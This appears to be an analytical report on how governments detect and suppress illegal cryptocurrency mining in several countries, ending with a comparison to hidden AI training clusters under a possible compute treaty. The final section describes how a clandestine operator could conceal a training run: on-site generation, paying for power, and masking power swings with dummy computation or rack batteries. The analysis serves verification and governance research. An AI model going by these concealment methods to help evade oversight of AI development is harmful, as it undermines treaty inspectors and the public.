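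Police did find some large mining farms in Abkhazia. In February 2023 they seized 171 machines from a car repair shop in the capital, Sukhumi, close to the offices of the state utility, according to JAMnews. A 560 kW load so near the utility encourages the common suspicion that officials leave big farms alone, but the utility's metering was so poor that it could have missed the farm.

Most raids in Malaysia end without an arrest, but that doesn't show whether officials protect the miners. Someone may be warning the miners, or the miners may be bribing police. The machines also run unattended and some tenants use stolen identities, so police may find nobody to arrest even without corruption. Small fines give miners little reason to stop, even without official help. Charges against police or utility staff, or repeated raids on buildings that somebody had just emptied, would be better evidence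 of official protection.

The Malaysian utility is also unlikely to tolerate theft as a policy, because it loses money on every theft. An individual employee could still profit from ignoring one.

### What ended the tolerance?

Kazakhstan's power shortage made mining a political problem in autumn 2021, but the government did not act decisively until the following year. On 24 November D. Turganov, a member of parliament from the ruling party, complained in a written question to the deputy prime minister that he could see no effective measures against grey miners and no proper coordination between state bodies. Deadly unrest followed in January 2022. On 8 February President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev gave the government new instructions, which led to rotating checks by mobile groups, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Ministry of Digital Development, Innovation and Aerospace Industry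 developed comprehensive measures*. Ten days later the groups began the raids that closed 34 sites in three days.

The timing suggests that the shortage alone wasn't enough to prompt action. The unrest gave Tokayev a reason and an opportunity to weaken the Nazarbayev family, and the agency named Bolat Nazarbayev two days after the arrest of his nephew Kairat Satybaldy. IntelliNews treats the two events as part of the same campaign. Part of the wait may also have been ordinary administrative delay, because Tokayev had already called for faster checks in late 2021. Most of the 106 businesses probably had nothing to do with the Nazarbayevs. The shortage explains why the agency was looking for miners, but rivalry within the elite best explains why it publicly named such powerful owners.

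Kazakhstan has not turned against mining itself. Government rules of 18 July 2026 set out how to carry out "strategic digital mining", under an earlier resolution marked for official use only. Astana Hub, the technology park that miners had used for tax benefits, is one of the bodies the rules define.

In Abkhazia, Russia's limits on electricity had an effect before its prices did. Russia had allotted Abkhazia 250 million kWh for January 2023, and Abkhazia used much more. On 6 February, Bzhania set up a headquarters to fight illegal mining, and police seized over a thousand machines in three weeks. Russia later charged 3.90 roubles per kWh for November and December 2023, or 900 million roubles (about $9.7 million) in total.

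At that price, tolerating miners became expensive. If they drew 40 MW, the lower end of the utility's later estimate, their electricity would cost:

40,000 kW × 730 hours × 3.90 roubles ≈ 114 million roubles a month

Abkhaz households paid only 10 million roubles for electricity in January 2023. The government could no longer treat the miners' power as free electricity from Russia, though it could still blame the whole shortage on the miners. The pressure eased temporarily in the winter of 2024–25, when Russia supplied 327 million kWh as free humanitarian aid.

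Even during a severe shortage, Abkhaz politicians disagreed about whether to ban all mining. On 18 December 2024 a member of parliament, Adgur Kharazia, shot and killed his colleague Vakhtang Golandzia and wounded another, Kan Kvarchia. Eyewitnesses told JAMnews that the politicians had been arguing over whether to ban mining completely or allow it at small hydropower plants. At the time, miners who generated their own electricity could still work legally, and a complete ban would have ended that exemption.

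The killing is not good evidence that miners had protectors in parliament. JAMnews describes Kharazia, the gunman, as a fierce opponent of mining. A politician could also support an exemption for hydropower without taking miners' money, since those plants don't have to draw on the public grid. In *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin’s dark side*, written the day after the killing, Benson (2024) considered the motive unclear but probably linked to the economic crisis. Russia had cut off most of its funding to Abkhazia, and much of the territory had no electricity.

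*The Other Bitcoin Boom*, a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI, says, based on unnamed sources, that Russia's security service protects mining centres in the occupied Donbas region of Ukraine. Russian involvement in mining elsewhere is sometimes cited as evidence about Abkhazia, but the commentary makes no such specific claim about Abkhazia, where it notes that mining has fallen steeply since 2023.

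Public anger ended official tolerance of the Rafsanjan mining farm in Iran, at least for a time. A video of its machines spread online during the blackouts of January 2021, and the authorities closed it within days despite its permit, according to Al Arabiya's *Iran targets Bitcoin amid blackout pollution issues* (2021). By May the government was using spies to look for unlicensed miners, Fortune reported. Foreign pressure had mostly encouraged officials to tolerate mining, because sanctions made cryptocurrency more useful to the Iranian state.

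Iran still tolerates some mining, but less during shortages. Parliament voted on new penalties in December 2026 as the vice-president was warning that a gas shortage could force restrictions on factories, power stations and the public, according to Prime. The article parliament approved covers "any person" who mines without authorisation, which on paper leaves no exception for powerful owners. But if the ministry really did meet armed guards in 2021, it would need more than a new fine to stop such owners.

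Venezuela halted mining because of a corruption scandal inside the government. More than 15 licensed farms lost power after the arrest of Ramírez, who ran the regulator, CriptoNoticias reported, so the halt also hurt miners who had followed the rules. The United States had offered up to $5 million for information leading to Ramírez's arrest or conviction, according to ICE's *Los Más Buscados*. He kept running the regulator until his own government moved against him over the missing oil money, so foreign pressure doesn't seem to have been decisive.

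### Could they not find the sites, or would they not?

A government that is unwilling to find illegal mining sites should get better results as soon as its leaders change their minds, while one that is unable to find them should first need time, staff or new equipment. By this test, Kazakhstan was at least partly unwilling in late 2021, because its inspectors needed only three days to find sites in February 2022 once they had firm orders. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan credited "operational search activities", not a new technology. Some of that searching may have begun in secret months earlier, in which case the work took longer than three days.

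If López's account is true, the Venezuelan case is clearer, because police could already find miners from billing records in 2017. Inability alone would then be unlikely to explain the 2,304 machines in Maracay in 2024, although the farm may have opened shortly before the raid, or the electricity company's records may have deteriorated.

Iran doesn't fit either description well. Its electricity distributors have trouble finding a few machines in a flat. If the armed forces owned a mining farm, though, the energy ministry might know exactly where it was and want to close it but lack the power to enter, and the part of the government with that power would be unwilling to use it.

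Protection also changes the meaning of a capture rate. If a share s of all machines is off limits to inspectors, and they find a share r of the rest each year, their overall capture rate is:

overall rate = (1 − s) × r

Suppose inspectors find 10% of all illegal machines in a year. If no miners are protected, r, the share they find of the machines they can reach, is also 10%. If protection puts a third of the machines off limits, r is 15%, and if it puts two-thirds off limits, r is 30%. The same seizure total could therefore result from poor detection or from fairly good detection with many sites off limits. Better meters and drones would help in the first case, but in the second they would mostly find more of the unprotected miners.

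## Where did miners go when enforcement came?

In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a ban on cryptocurrency mining. China had about 46% of Bitcoin's hashrate that spring, and the state controls its territory and power companies far more tightly than Iran or Abkhazia does. Authorities forced 26 large mining hubs in Sichuan province to close. Industry analysts cited by Fortune (2021) said that more than 70% of the country's mining capacity went offline in one week in June.

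Miners can hide their location, but when they stop mining, the whole network's hashrate visibly drops. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre that maps mining, reported that hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021. If every Chinese miner had stopped and nothing had changed elsewhere, it would have fallen by about 46%. The eight-point difference could mean that miners in other countries were expanding, or that up to a sixth of China's miners carried on in secret.

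By 21 December, the network's computing power had almost returned to its level before the ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). So relocated and new machines replaced nearly all of the lost computing power in about six months.

### To Kazakhstan and out again

Kazakhstan borders China and had cheap power. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of machines crossing the border, and a sales manager at a large Kazakh mining company who got a surge of calls from would-be customers after the announcement. Fortune (2022) reported that an estimated 90,000 machines moved there within a few months. Kazakhstan's share of world hashrate rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August.

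The machines brought in by truck can't account for all of this. Even at 100 trillion guesses a second each, 90,000 machines would produce 9 exahashes per second (EH/s), about 40% of Kazakhstan's total that August. Kazakhstan's share had also grown almost sixfold before the ban, between September 2019 and April 2021. China's share fell from 75.5% to 46% over the same period, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021).

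The Chinese company BIT Mining gives some idea of how long a move took. In May 2021 it said it would invest $9.33 million in jointly building and running a site in Kazakhstan, according to DatacenterDynamics. By August it had delivered 7,849 machines to the country, but only 3,293 of them (42%) were running, Forkast's *Kazakhstan, hotbed for crypto mining, mulls restrictions amid power shortages* reports. If the whole planned investment was for housing these machines, it comes to about $1,200 each. Early in 2022, however, the company abandoned its project for a mining data centre in Kazakhstan.

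By then Kazakhstan was short of power. The grid operator began rationing electricity to miners in September 2021, according to CoinDesk's *Miners Look Away From Kazakhstan for Growth Opportunities* (2021). Xive began losing power at a metallurgical site in the southern city of Taraz after the site's owners filled in government paperwork about the miners there, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. Xive eventually closed the 10 MW operation, and some of its investors shipped their machines to Russia and the United States.

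In late January 2022 the authorities cut off miners for the rest of the month, according to Forkast. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that dozens of mining operations shut down. About 30% of the country's legal mining equipment left, according to DatacenterDynamics. If legal miners drew the 600 MW that the grid operator had estimated, the equipment that left would have drawn about 180 MW, equivalent to 60,000 machines at 3 kW each.

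Kazakhstan's hashrate rose from about 22 EH/s in August to a peak of 27.3 in October, then fell to 24.8 in January. Its share of the network dropped from 18.1% to 13.2% between August and January because the rest of the network grew faster. Most of the miners who left probably did so after the cut-off and the raids of February 2022, a period the Cambridge map does not cover.

### How Cambridge locates miners

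Only a mining pool can tell roughly where its members are, because their machines connect to its servers and the rest of the network sees only the pool. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance therefore asked several pools for help. Each one looked up the country of its members' internet addresses, added up the hashrate for each country and sent Cambridge the totals, but not the addresses. Cambridge combined the pools' figures and scaled them up:

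country's hashrate = country's share of the cooperating pools × hashrate of the whole network

The cooperating pools had only 32–38% of world hashrate, and most of them used to have their headquarters in China. Suppose they had 35%, and miners in China supplied 20% of their hashrate but only 10% of the rest. The map would put China's share of world hashrate at 20%, when the true figure was 13.5%.

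A change in the pools sampled can also look like migration. The US share of world hashrate more than doubled between January and June 2021, but the American pool Foundry joined the sample in February, so some of the increase may come from counting its existing customers for the first time. Cambridge did check the pools' figures against other public data before using them.

Disguised addresses are a bigger problem for anyone looking for illegal miners. A miner who connects through a virtual private network or another relay appears to be wherever the relay is. In August 2021 the map showed Ireland with 4.7% of world hashrate and Germany with 4.5%, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country. Cambridge argues that miners normally prefer a nearby relay, since a long detour delays their results and costs them some income. But it accepts that a sudden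 ban changes their incentives.

Iran's figures were probably wrong for the same reason. On the map, its hashrate fell from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021 to 0.23 EH/s in January 2022. If miners used the small, old machines that the Iranian parliament's research centre later assumed, 0.23 EH/s would mean about 16,000 machines nationwide. Inspectors found 9,404 in Tehran alone during part of 2022. Most Iranian miners probably kept mining but disguised their addresses or used pools outside the sample.

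The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance has not updated its map since January 2022. Its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 mining companies, covering 48% of world hashrate, but collected no data from China. The survey was voluntary and companies had to pass an eligibility check, so it is unlikely to have reached illegal miners anywhere.

### How much mining stayed in China?

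On the Cambridge map, China's hashrate was zero in July and August 2021 and 30.5 EH/s in September, 22.3% of the world total. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. Cambridge thinks many miners had kept running behind foreign relays, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones.

The network's total hashrate supports this explanation. Cambridge's figures imply that world hashrate rose by only about 16 EH/s between August and September. Even if every added machine was in China, the remaining 14 EH/s or so of China's reported increase must have been running in August but attributed to other countries, unless miners elsewhere switched off that much capacity in the same month or shipped the machines back to China.

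By January 2022 China had 21.1% of world hashrate, or about 40 EH/s. It had nearly 90 EH/s before the ban, so the map suggests that a little under half of its mining had survived or returned. Between August and January, world hashrate rose by about 67 EH/s. The United States added 28 EH/s, while China went from zero to 40. Much of the recovery that looked like successful relocation abroad was therefore mining that had never really left China.

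More recently, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), from the mining services company Luxor's Hashrate Index, put China at 14.1% of the world's hashrate in late 2025, or 145 EH/s. The analytics firm CryptoQuant estimated 15–20%, according to Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. The table's 2021 and 2022 figures come from Cambridge and its 2026 figures from Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

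| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Iran | 4.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

China's 12.2% share was about 115 EH/s. At Cambridge's mid-2024 estimate for the industry, 28.2 joules per trillion guesses, that would take roughly a million machines drawing about 3,200 MW in total. This is three times the load of all mining in Kazakhstan at the height of its boom, although China has banned mining for five years.

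Sales of mining machines provide evidence that doesn't depend on internet addresses. Canaan, which makes the machines, got 2.8% of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, Reuters reports. Canaan attributed the increase partly to US tariffs, which disrupted its American sales, and some buyers in China may have sent the machines abroad. Still, the increase is consistent with the hashrate estimates.

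Mining may have continued in China because officials tolerated it, rather than because they couldn't find it. Canaan pointed out that making and selling mining machines is still legal there, so the government hasn't used its easiest point of control. An unnamed source at a machine maker told Reuters that some local governments had overbuilt data centres and had spare electricity and computing capacity. A miner in Xinjiang, a region in the far west with more power than it can export, described new projects under construction. Officials probably wouldn't need drones to find projects like these.

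When the authorities acted in Xinjiang in December 2025, about 400,000 machines went offline, according to Philpot's update for early 2026. Iran's authorities had found only about 300,000 in more than six years. But China's estimated hashrate fell by only 20 EH/s, from 145 to 125. That drop works out to 50 trillion guesses a second per machine, about half what a fairly modern machine can do. The machines may have been old, the count may be too high, or many of the machines may have been running again by the time of the estimate.

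### Why the machines are easy to move

Chinese miners were already moving every year before mining was banned. They used coal power in Xinjiang during the dry season and moved to Sichuan when the rains made hydropower cheap. Rauchs reported that in 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the wet season to 61.1% at the season's peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. By 2021 many miners must have had the trucks, contacts and experience for a long move.

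Mining machines also work independently of each other. An owner with 100 of them can move 20 to a new site while the other 80 keep running, and the 20 start earning as soon as they connect to a pool. Most are cooled by fans, so a new site needs airflow but no plumbing. They also use little internet data, because with the protocol most pools use, each machine gets a small amount of data from the pool and then generates its own work. An ordinary mobile connection is probably enough.

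The machines can also move without their owners. The study of Kazakhstan's mining describes a surge in equipment trading in Kazakhstan as Chinese owners sold machines they could no longer legally use. A buyer doesn't have to know much about the seller, since a working machine earns the same whoever owns it. Larger operators can buy mining containers, which come with racks and fans installed and can be moved by lorry.

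Miners can move their machines but not their electricity supply. BIT Mining's machines reached Kazakhstan but sat idle, apparently because there was nowhere to plug them in. In the Cambridge survey, 47% of companies rated the lack of places to install machines as a high or more severe constraint on their growth. Miners who steal electricity have an advantage because they can take over an empty shop without waiting for a new connection.

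### Shorter moves

Malaysian miners move between empty shops and deserted houses, according to The Star. Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, the deputy energy minister who chairs the national committee on illegal mining, thinks this proves that organised crime is involved. It may be involved, but a small operator would have the same reasons to move.

Moving costs very little. At the prices that Philpot gives for mid-2026, a machine making 100 trillion guesses a second earns about $3 a day. Two days of downtime therefore cost $6, while a seizure costs the owner a machine worth about $1,200:

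$6 ÷ $1,200 = 0.5%

Excluding the cost of the van and the rent, a move pays for itself if it lowers the chance of seizure by half a percentage point. Even a miner who moved every month would lose only about 7% of the year's income. Splitting machines between sites also reduces the expected loss from a raid. The miners raided in Johor had spread their machines over four premises, so a raid on only one would have left about three-quarters of the business running.

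Because miners moved, the 13,827 premises that Malaysia's national utility counted may include the same operators several times. The number of people mining could be far smaller than the number of premises.

In Abkhazia, police went from finding well over a hundred machines in a repair shop in 2023 to finding 45 or fewer in each of the homes they raided in autumn 2026. With so few cases, this change could reflect where police happened to look, but it fits miners' incentive to stay below the threshold for criminal charges.

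Some of these machines must have crossed a border, and customs officers, not power inspectors, made the seizure in Ochamchira. But the owner could have bought the machines from another miner or brought them in before the import ban, so the seizure doesn't prove recent smuggling. Cheap electricity is a clear reason to smuggle machines into Abkhazia. RUSI gives a price of $0.005 per kWh there and $0.073 in Kazakhstan. At those prices, a 3.3 kW machine would use about $12 of power a month in Abkhazia and about $175 in Kazakhstan.

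After China's ban, Laos started a programme that let a few companies mine with surplus hydropower, according to DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025). In October 2025 the government said it would end the programme and probably stop supplying miners with electricity by early 2026, because they had created few jobs and used too much power in the dry season. Yet Philpot's estimate of Laos's hashrate for June 2026 was 8 EH/s, up from 5 EH/s a year earlier. Either the cut-off came late or it didn't reach most of the miners.

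Thai police seized dozens of machines from abandoned houses near Bangkok in March 2025. In July 2026 the government announced a larger operation against miners stealing power (Tomas, 2026, *Thailand Cracks Down on Massive Bitcoin Power Theft Ring*). The method resembles the one used in Malaysia, but there is no good evidence that the same operators crossed the border. Bitcoin's software halved the reward per block in April 2024, and Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told DW that mining has since made sense only with extremely cheap or stolen power. This would encourage theft in both countries at the same time, even if no miners moved between them.

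### Do crackdowns only displace mining?

For Bitcoin as a whole, the argument that bans only displace mining is strong. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains the mechanism: when some machines stop, the others share the same reward. After the fall of 38% in June 2021, and once the network had made its puzzle easier, each remaining machine's expected income in coins rose by a factor of:

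1 ÷ (1 − 0.38) = 1.61

China's ban therefore raised the income of miners elsewhere by about 60%, which helped finance new sites. World hashrate should eventually recover after a ban, as it did in 2021, unless the ban also lowers the price of the coin.

Moving can also make mining dirtier. The renewable share of Bitcoin's electricity fell from 42% in 2020 to 25% by August 2021, according to research reported by Fortune (2022), because miners had left Chinese hydropower and some had moved to places that burn dirtier coal.

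A single country can still reduce mining on its own territory. Kazakhstan had about 15 EH/s of hashrate in June 2026. At Cambridge's mid-2024 figure for mining efficiency, that would draw roughly 420 MW, compared with over 1,000 MW in autumn 2021. Philpot attributes the decline to years of rationing, compulsory coin sales and action against illegal operators, though low coin prices must have contributed. Some of the machines went to Russia and the United States, but that didn't matter to Kazakhstan's government, which wanted to recover the electricity they used.

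Philpot's hashrate estimates don't list Abkhazia separately, so they can't confirm the steep fall in mining that RUSI noted there. Malaysia shows little sign of a fall. Cambridge's figures imply about 5.5 EH/s there in August 2021, and Philpot's estimate for 2026 is about 6 EH/s, including legal mining. Malaysian miners may be using less power than in 2021, because newer machines do more work with the same electricity, but thousands of raids have not driven the industry out.

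Venezuela's estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June 2026, even though the government reaffirmed its total ban on mining in May. The estimates are rounded, so the increase could easily be an error. But a Hashrate Index contributor who studied the country says the state runs most of the mining there. If so, the ban mainly removes the state's competitors.

After Iran's mining collapsed during the war, almost every other country Philpot covers also lost hashrate between March and June 2026. The figures therefore don't show Iran's mining moving elsewhere, although Philpot concludes that regional shocks redistribute mining rather than remove it. Iran's machines may be in storage, broken or waiting for the power to return.

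The largest recent fall in mining had little to do with enforcement. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and world hashrate fell 12% from its December peak. That drop of about 126 EH/s was six times the fall in China after the Xinjiang shutdowns. The United States, which had no national ban, lost 30 EH/s between March and June alone.

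## How does an AI training cluster differ from a mining farm?

An AI training cluster is a group of chips that work together to train one model. From outside it can look much like a mining farm, because both are buildings full of machines that turn electricity into heat. Several large mining companies now run both. The economics are very different, because a cluster's chips cost far more than the electricity they use. The chips also depend on each other in a way that mining machines don't.

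| | Illegal mining farm | AI training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Power per site | 3 kW to several MW | A few MW to several hundred MW |
| Hardware per MW | $0.4–0.9 million | $30–40 million |
| Chip suppliers | Three firms have over 99% of the market | A handful of designers, mostly using one manufacturer |
| Links between machines | None; an ordinary internet connection is enough | A dedicated high-speed network |
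| Cooling | Fans | Fans for older chips, liquid for the newest |
| Staff | A few people with basic electrical skills | Specialists in power, networks and training software |
| Shape of the load | Steady | Swings within seconds unless the operator smooths it |
| First income | Within days of connecting | None until somebody uses the finished model |

### Chips that wait for each other

Training proceeds in short rounds. Each chip processes its own share of the data, then all the chips exchange results before any can start the next round, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. One slow chip therefore delays all the others.

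The exchange needs its own network. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 GB200s, a recent Nvidia chip. Each chip has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the others, and this network uses 8–9% of the site's power. A Malaysian miner can move to another empty shop with a van, but moving AI racks after installation isn't practical, according to the paper, because workers would have to lay much of the fibre again.

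Splitting a cluster among many small sites is also hard. Choukse and colleagues note that one training job can span several data centres, and that some methods let chips carry on without waiting for each other, though these make the model somewhat less accurate. An operator could probably divide a cluster between a few buildings with good network links, but spreading it across 50 flats, as miners might do with their machines, would be much harder.

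Chips that need liquid cooling can still run in traditional air-cooled buildings. Meta did this with the GB200, which draws up to 1.2 kW, by placing two cooling racks beside each rack of 36 chips. It budgeted about 49 kW for each rack of chips, so two racks of chips draw more than the average site that Malaysian police raid. The H100, an older Nvidia chip, needed no cooling racks in Meta's comparison.

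Finding staff may be harder. Adam Sullivan, head of the mining company Core Scientific, told DCD, the magazine of DatacenterDynamics, that even gigawatt-scale (1,000 MW) mining had required people from traditional data centres. AI servers also need cleaner rooms and closer temperature control than mining machines do. Meta's account of managing power at its site has 21 authors, and power management is only one of the jobs involved.

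### How much power would a secret training run need?

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, called FLOP. Take a run of 10^25 FLOP, the size above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Real training runs achieve only part of that, say 40%:

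10^25 ÷ (989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds in a day) ≈ 292,500 chip-days

That is 3,250 chips working for 90 days. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that a 150 MW site could hold 108,000 H100s, or about 1.4 kW per chip including servers, network and supporting machines. At that rate the cluster would draw about 4.5 MW, but the 150 MW seems to exclude the building's cooling. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which would make the total about 5.9 MW.

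Both figures are below the roughly 7 MW that the machines in the Maracay mine drew. The table shows how much training H100s could do in 90 days on the power of other sites, with cooling excluded throughout.

| Site | Load | Possible training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 16 H100s | 22 kW | 5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Average Malaysian raid | 80 kW | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Cluster of 3,250 H100s | 4.5 MW | 10^25 FLOP |
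| Maracay mine | 7 MW | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |

Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, when Epoch AI estimated the load of its computing equipment at 946 MW. Its chips are newer than H100s, so it could do perhaps twice as much training as the table shows.

An operator who trains more slowly can use a smaller site. Performing the same 10^25 FLOP over a year takes 800 H100s drawing 1.1 MW. Newer chips reduce the load further. Ardestani and colleagues expected each GB200 to do 2.4 times as much training as an H100, at about 1.8 kW per chip for the site they built. About 330 GB200s could finish the run in a year on 0.6 MW, the load of roughly 180 mining machines. If a treaty sets a fixed limit in FLOP, the smallest site that can exceed it will shrink with each generation of chips.

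The largest runs today are about a hundred times bigger. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest model of 2026, which he thinks is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. An Epoch AI summary still lists xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run, but that entry is probably out of date, since Epoch also says that the computing used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year.

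A training run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would need about 450 MW with H100s or 240 MW with GB200s. KEGOC estimated that Kazakhstan's grey miners together drew 300–400 MW in 2021, and they were spread over many sites.

Whether hidden training resembles hidden mining depends largely on the size of training run that a treaty bans. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, inspectors are looking for a site that draws roughly as much power as a power station produces. If it is 10^25, they are looking for a site smaller than some illegal mines. If it is near 10^23, they are looking for loads that fit in a row of shops, as the Malaysian utility was.

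### Why steal the electricity?

Sixteen H100s would cost about $500,000 at roughly $30,000 each. This price is an assumption, but it fits Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which puts AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars apiece. At ten cents per kWh, running them for a year costs:

22.4 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.10 ≈ $20,000

A year of electricity for 16 H100s costs 4% of the price of the chips, so their owner would have to steal power for 25 years to cover that price. A mining machine uses about $2,900 of electricity a year at the same rate and costs between $1,200 and $2,900, judging by the values that Malaysian and Kazakh authorities put on seized machines. A year of stolen electricity is therefore worth between one and 2.4 times the price of the machine.

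Larger sites show the same gap. Nazar Khan, chief operating officer of the mining company TeraWulf, said the company spends about $500,000 per MW to build a mining site and $7–8 million per MW to build one for AI (Harper, 2025, *Can bitcoin miners use AI bottlenecks to their advantage?*). TeraWulf's AI customer spends another $30–40 million per MW on chips and other equipment. Epoch AI's estimate of $44 million per MW of server power, including buildings, is consistent with these figures. At ten cents per kWh, a megawatt of electricity for a year costs about $0.9 million, or roughly 2% of the cost of building and equipping an AI site.

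Electricity makes up over 80% of miners' cash running costs, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, even though the companies it surveyed paid a median of only 4.5 cents per kWh. Ardestani and colleagues worry less about the electricity bill than about leaving available power unused, because that means less computing.

Stealing all the electricity for the 10^25 FLOP training run would save about $1.3 million, while the chips would cost nearly $100 million. Theft would therefore lose the operator money on average if it raised the chance of losing the chips by more than about 1.3 percentage points. A sensible AI operator, unlike the miners in Malaysia's count, would pay for the electricity, so searches for missing electricity would not detect the cluster.

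An operator might still bypass a meter to keep the consumption out of the records, but a utility with decent meters should notice a loss of 4.5 MW or more. Generating power on site would be safer, because the site needn't appear in a utility's accounts. Crusoe, a company that began by mining cryptocurrency with waste gas at oil wells, told DCD that it owned 230 MW of gas-fired generating equipment and that waste gas still powered some of its AI computing.

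Mining also brings in money sooner than AI training. A mining machine earns its first coins soon after it joins a pool, while a training run earns nothing for months, and a secret model may never earn anything openly. Its backers would have to be able to go without that income, as a government or a rich company can. A fall in the coin price can shut down miners, as it did in 2026, but it would not stop clandestine training.

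### A load that jumps every few seconds

The chips in an AI training cluster use nearly their maximum power while they calculate and little more than their idle power while they exchange results. In production data from large training jobs, Choukse and colleagues found that each cycle lasts from about one second to tens of seconds. Because the chips switch between the two phases together, the swings in their power use add up across the site.

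*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an H100's power draw as 700 W at full load and about 100 W at idle. With power-supply losses included, grid demand would swing by 667 W per chip, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips. At that rate, demand from the cluster of 3,250 H100s could swing by 2.2 MW every few seconds, nearly half its load. Fortune's *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) quotes Drew Baglino, whose company is developing equipment to manage these fluctuations, as saying that demand can jump 50% above a site's design capacity for a split second.

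Mining uses power much more steadily than AI training, but only because miners choose to run their machines that way. Mike Maniscalco, chief technology officer of the data centre company Applied Digital, told DCD that a mining machine can go from full power to almost nothing within seconds or minutes. Miners rarely do this. The companies in the Cambridge survey reported cutting their consumption by 888 million kWh in 2023. If they used about half of the industry's electricity, as their share of hashrate suggests, the cut was less than 2% of their consumption.

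Ordinary billing meters would miss these swings in load. The meters in the Iranian detection study recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and Malaysia's smart meters send readings daily. A load that jumps every few seconds looks flat when averaged over 15 minutes. On a small local line, the swings could make the neighbours' lights flicker, but a utility would need faster instruments to measure them. Even then, it could mistake the cluster for heavy industry. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that a grid reliability official in Texas has compared the load of AI data centres to that of steel mills.

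Operators can also hide the power swings. Meta's software runs pointless calculations on the chips whenever they would otherwise be idle. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the pulses completely and slowed the main work by less than 3%. *EasyRider* (2026) describes batteries and filters built into each rack's power supply. When the rack's power drops by 80%, they spread the change in demand on the grid over tens of seconds.

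Companies developed these tools for legitimate reasons. Power swings can damage generators and, according to *EasyRider*, have kept some new data centres from winning approval. A clandestine operator could use the same equipment to make a training cluster's load look much like the steady load of a mine. Large swings might therefore suggest training, but a steady load is only weak evidence against it.

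### No world total for AI

Anyone can estimate Bitcoin's hashrate because a miner has to publish a winning block to be paid. The network's software sets the difficulty of the puzzle, so the average number of guesses needed for a block is known:

world hashrate ≈ average guesses needed per block ÷ average seconds between blocks

Bitcoin's estimated total hashrate at the end of 2024 was 796 EH/s. This includes every machine mining Bitcoin, licensed or not, so subtracting the hashrate of known sites shows how much is unaccounted for. The Cambridge survey covered companies with 48% of the network's hashrate, so its researchers knew the other 52% existed, though no one had reported its location. Luck alone moves the daily estimate by about 8%, so the method can't pick out one small country, but it did show the effect of China's ban within weeks.

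Unlike mining, AI training isn't recorded on a shared ledger, and a cluster doesn't need to send its results to anybody. Epoch AI instead estimates the world's AI computing power from chip sales, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100 chip). *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, assumes that chips go into use three months after sale and estimates a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2026. The large sites that Epoch AI tracks held 5.2 million of these, or 26%.

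The remaining 15 million H100-equivalents would be enough for about 4,600 clusters the size of the one in the example, though almost all of that computing power is presumably doing ordinary work. The example cluster would be only 0.016% of the world total, far too small for an estimate based on sales to reveal. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that roughly 15 million H100-equivalents had been delivered, about 5 million fewer than the later estimate of the world total. That difference, which reflects later sales and perhaps a change of method, is 1,600 times the size of the example cluster.

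Nearly every Bitcoin ASIC that is running is mining, but even an exact count of AI chips wouldn't show what they were computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest, probably most of the total, was used for thousands of other customers.

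Trade records can show that some chips are missing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which describes the gap as consistent with smuggling. The $3.2 billion difference would equip over 100 MW at $30 million of hardware per MW, or more than 20 clusters like the one in the example. This is useful evidence that large quantities went missing, but it doesn't show which buildings they are in.

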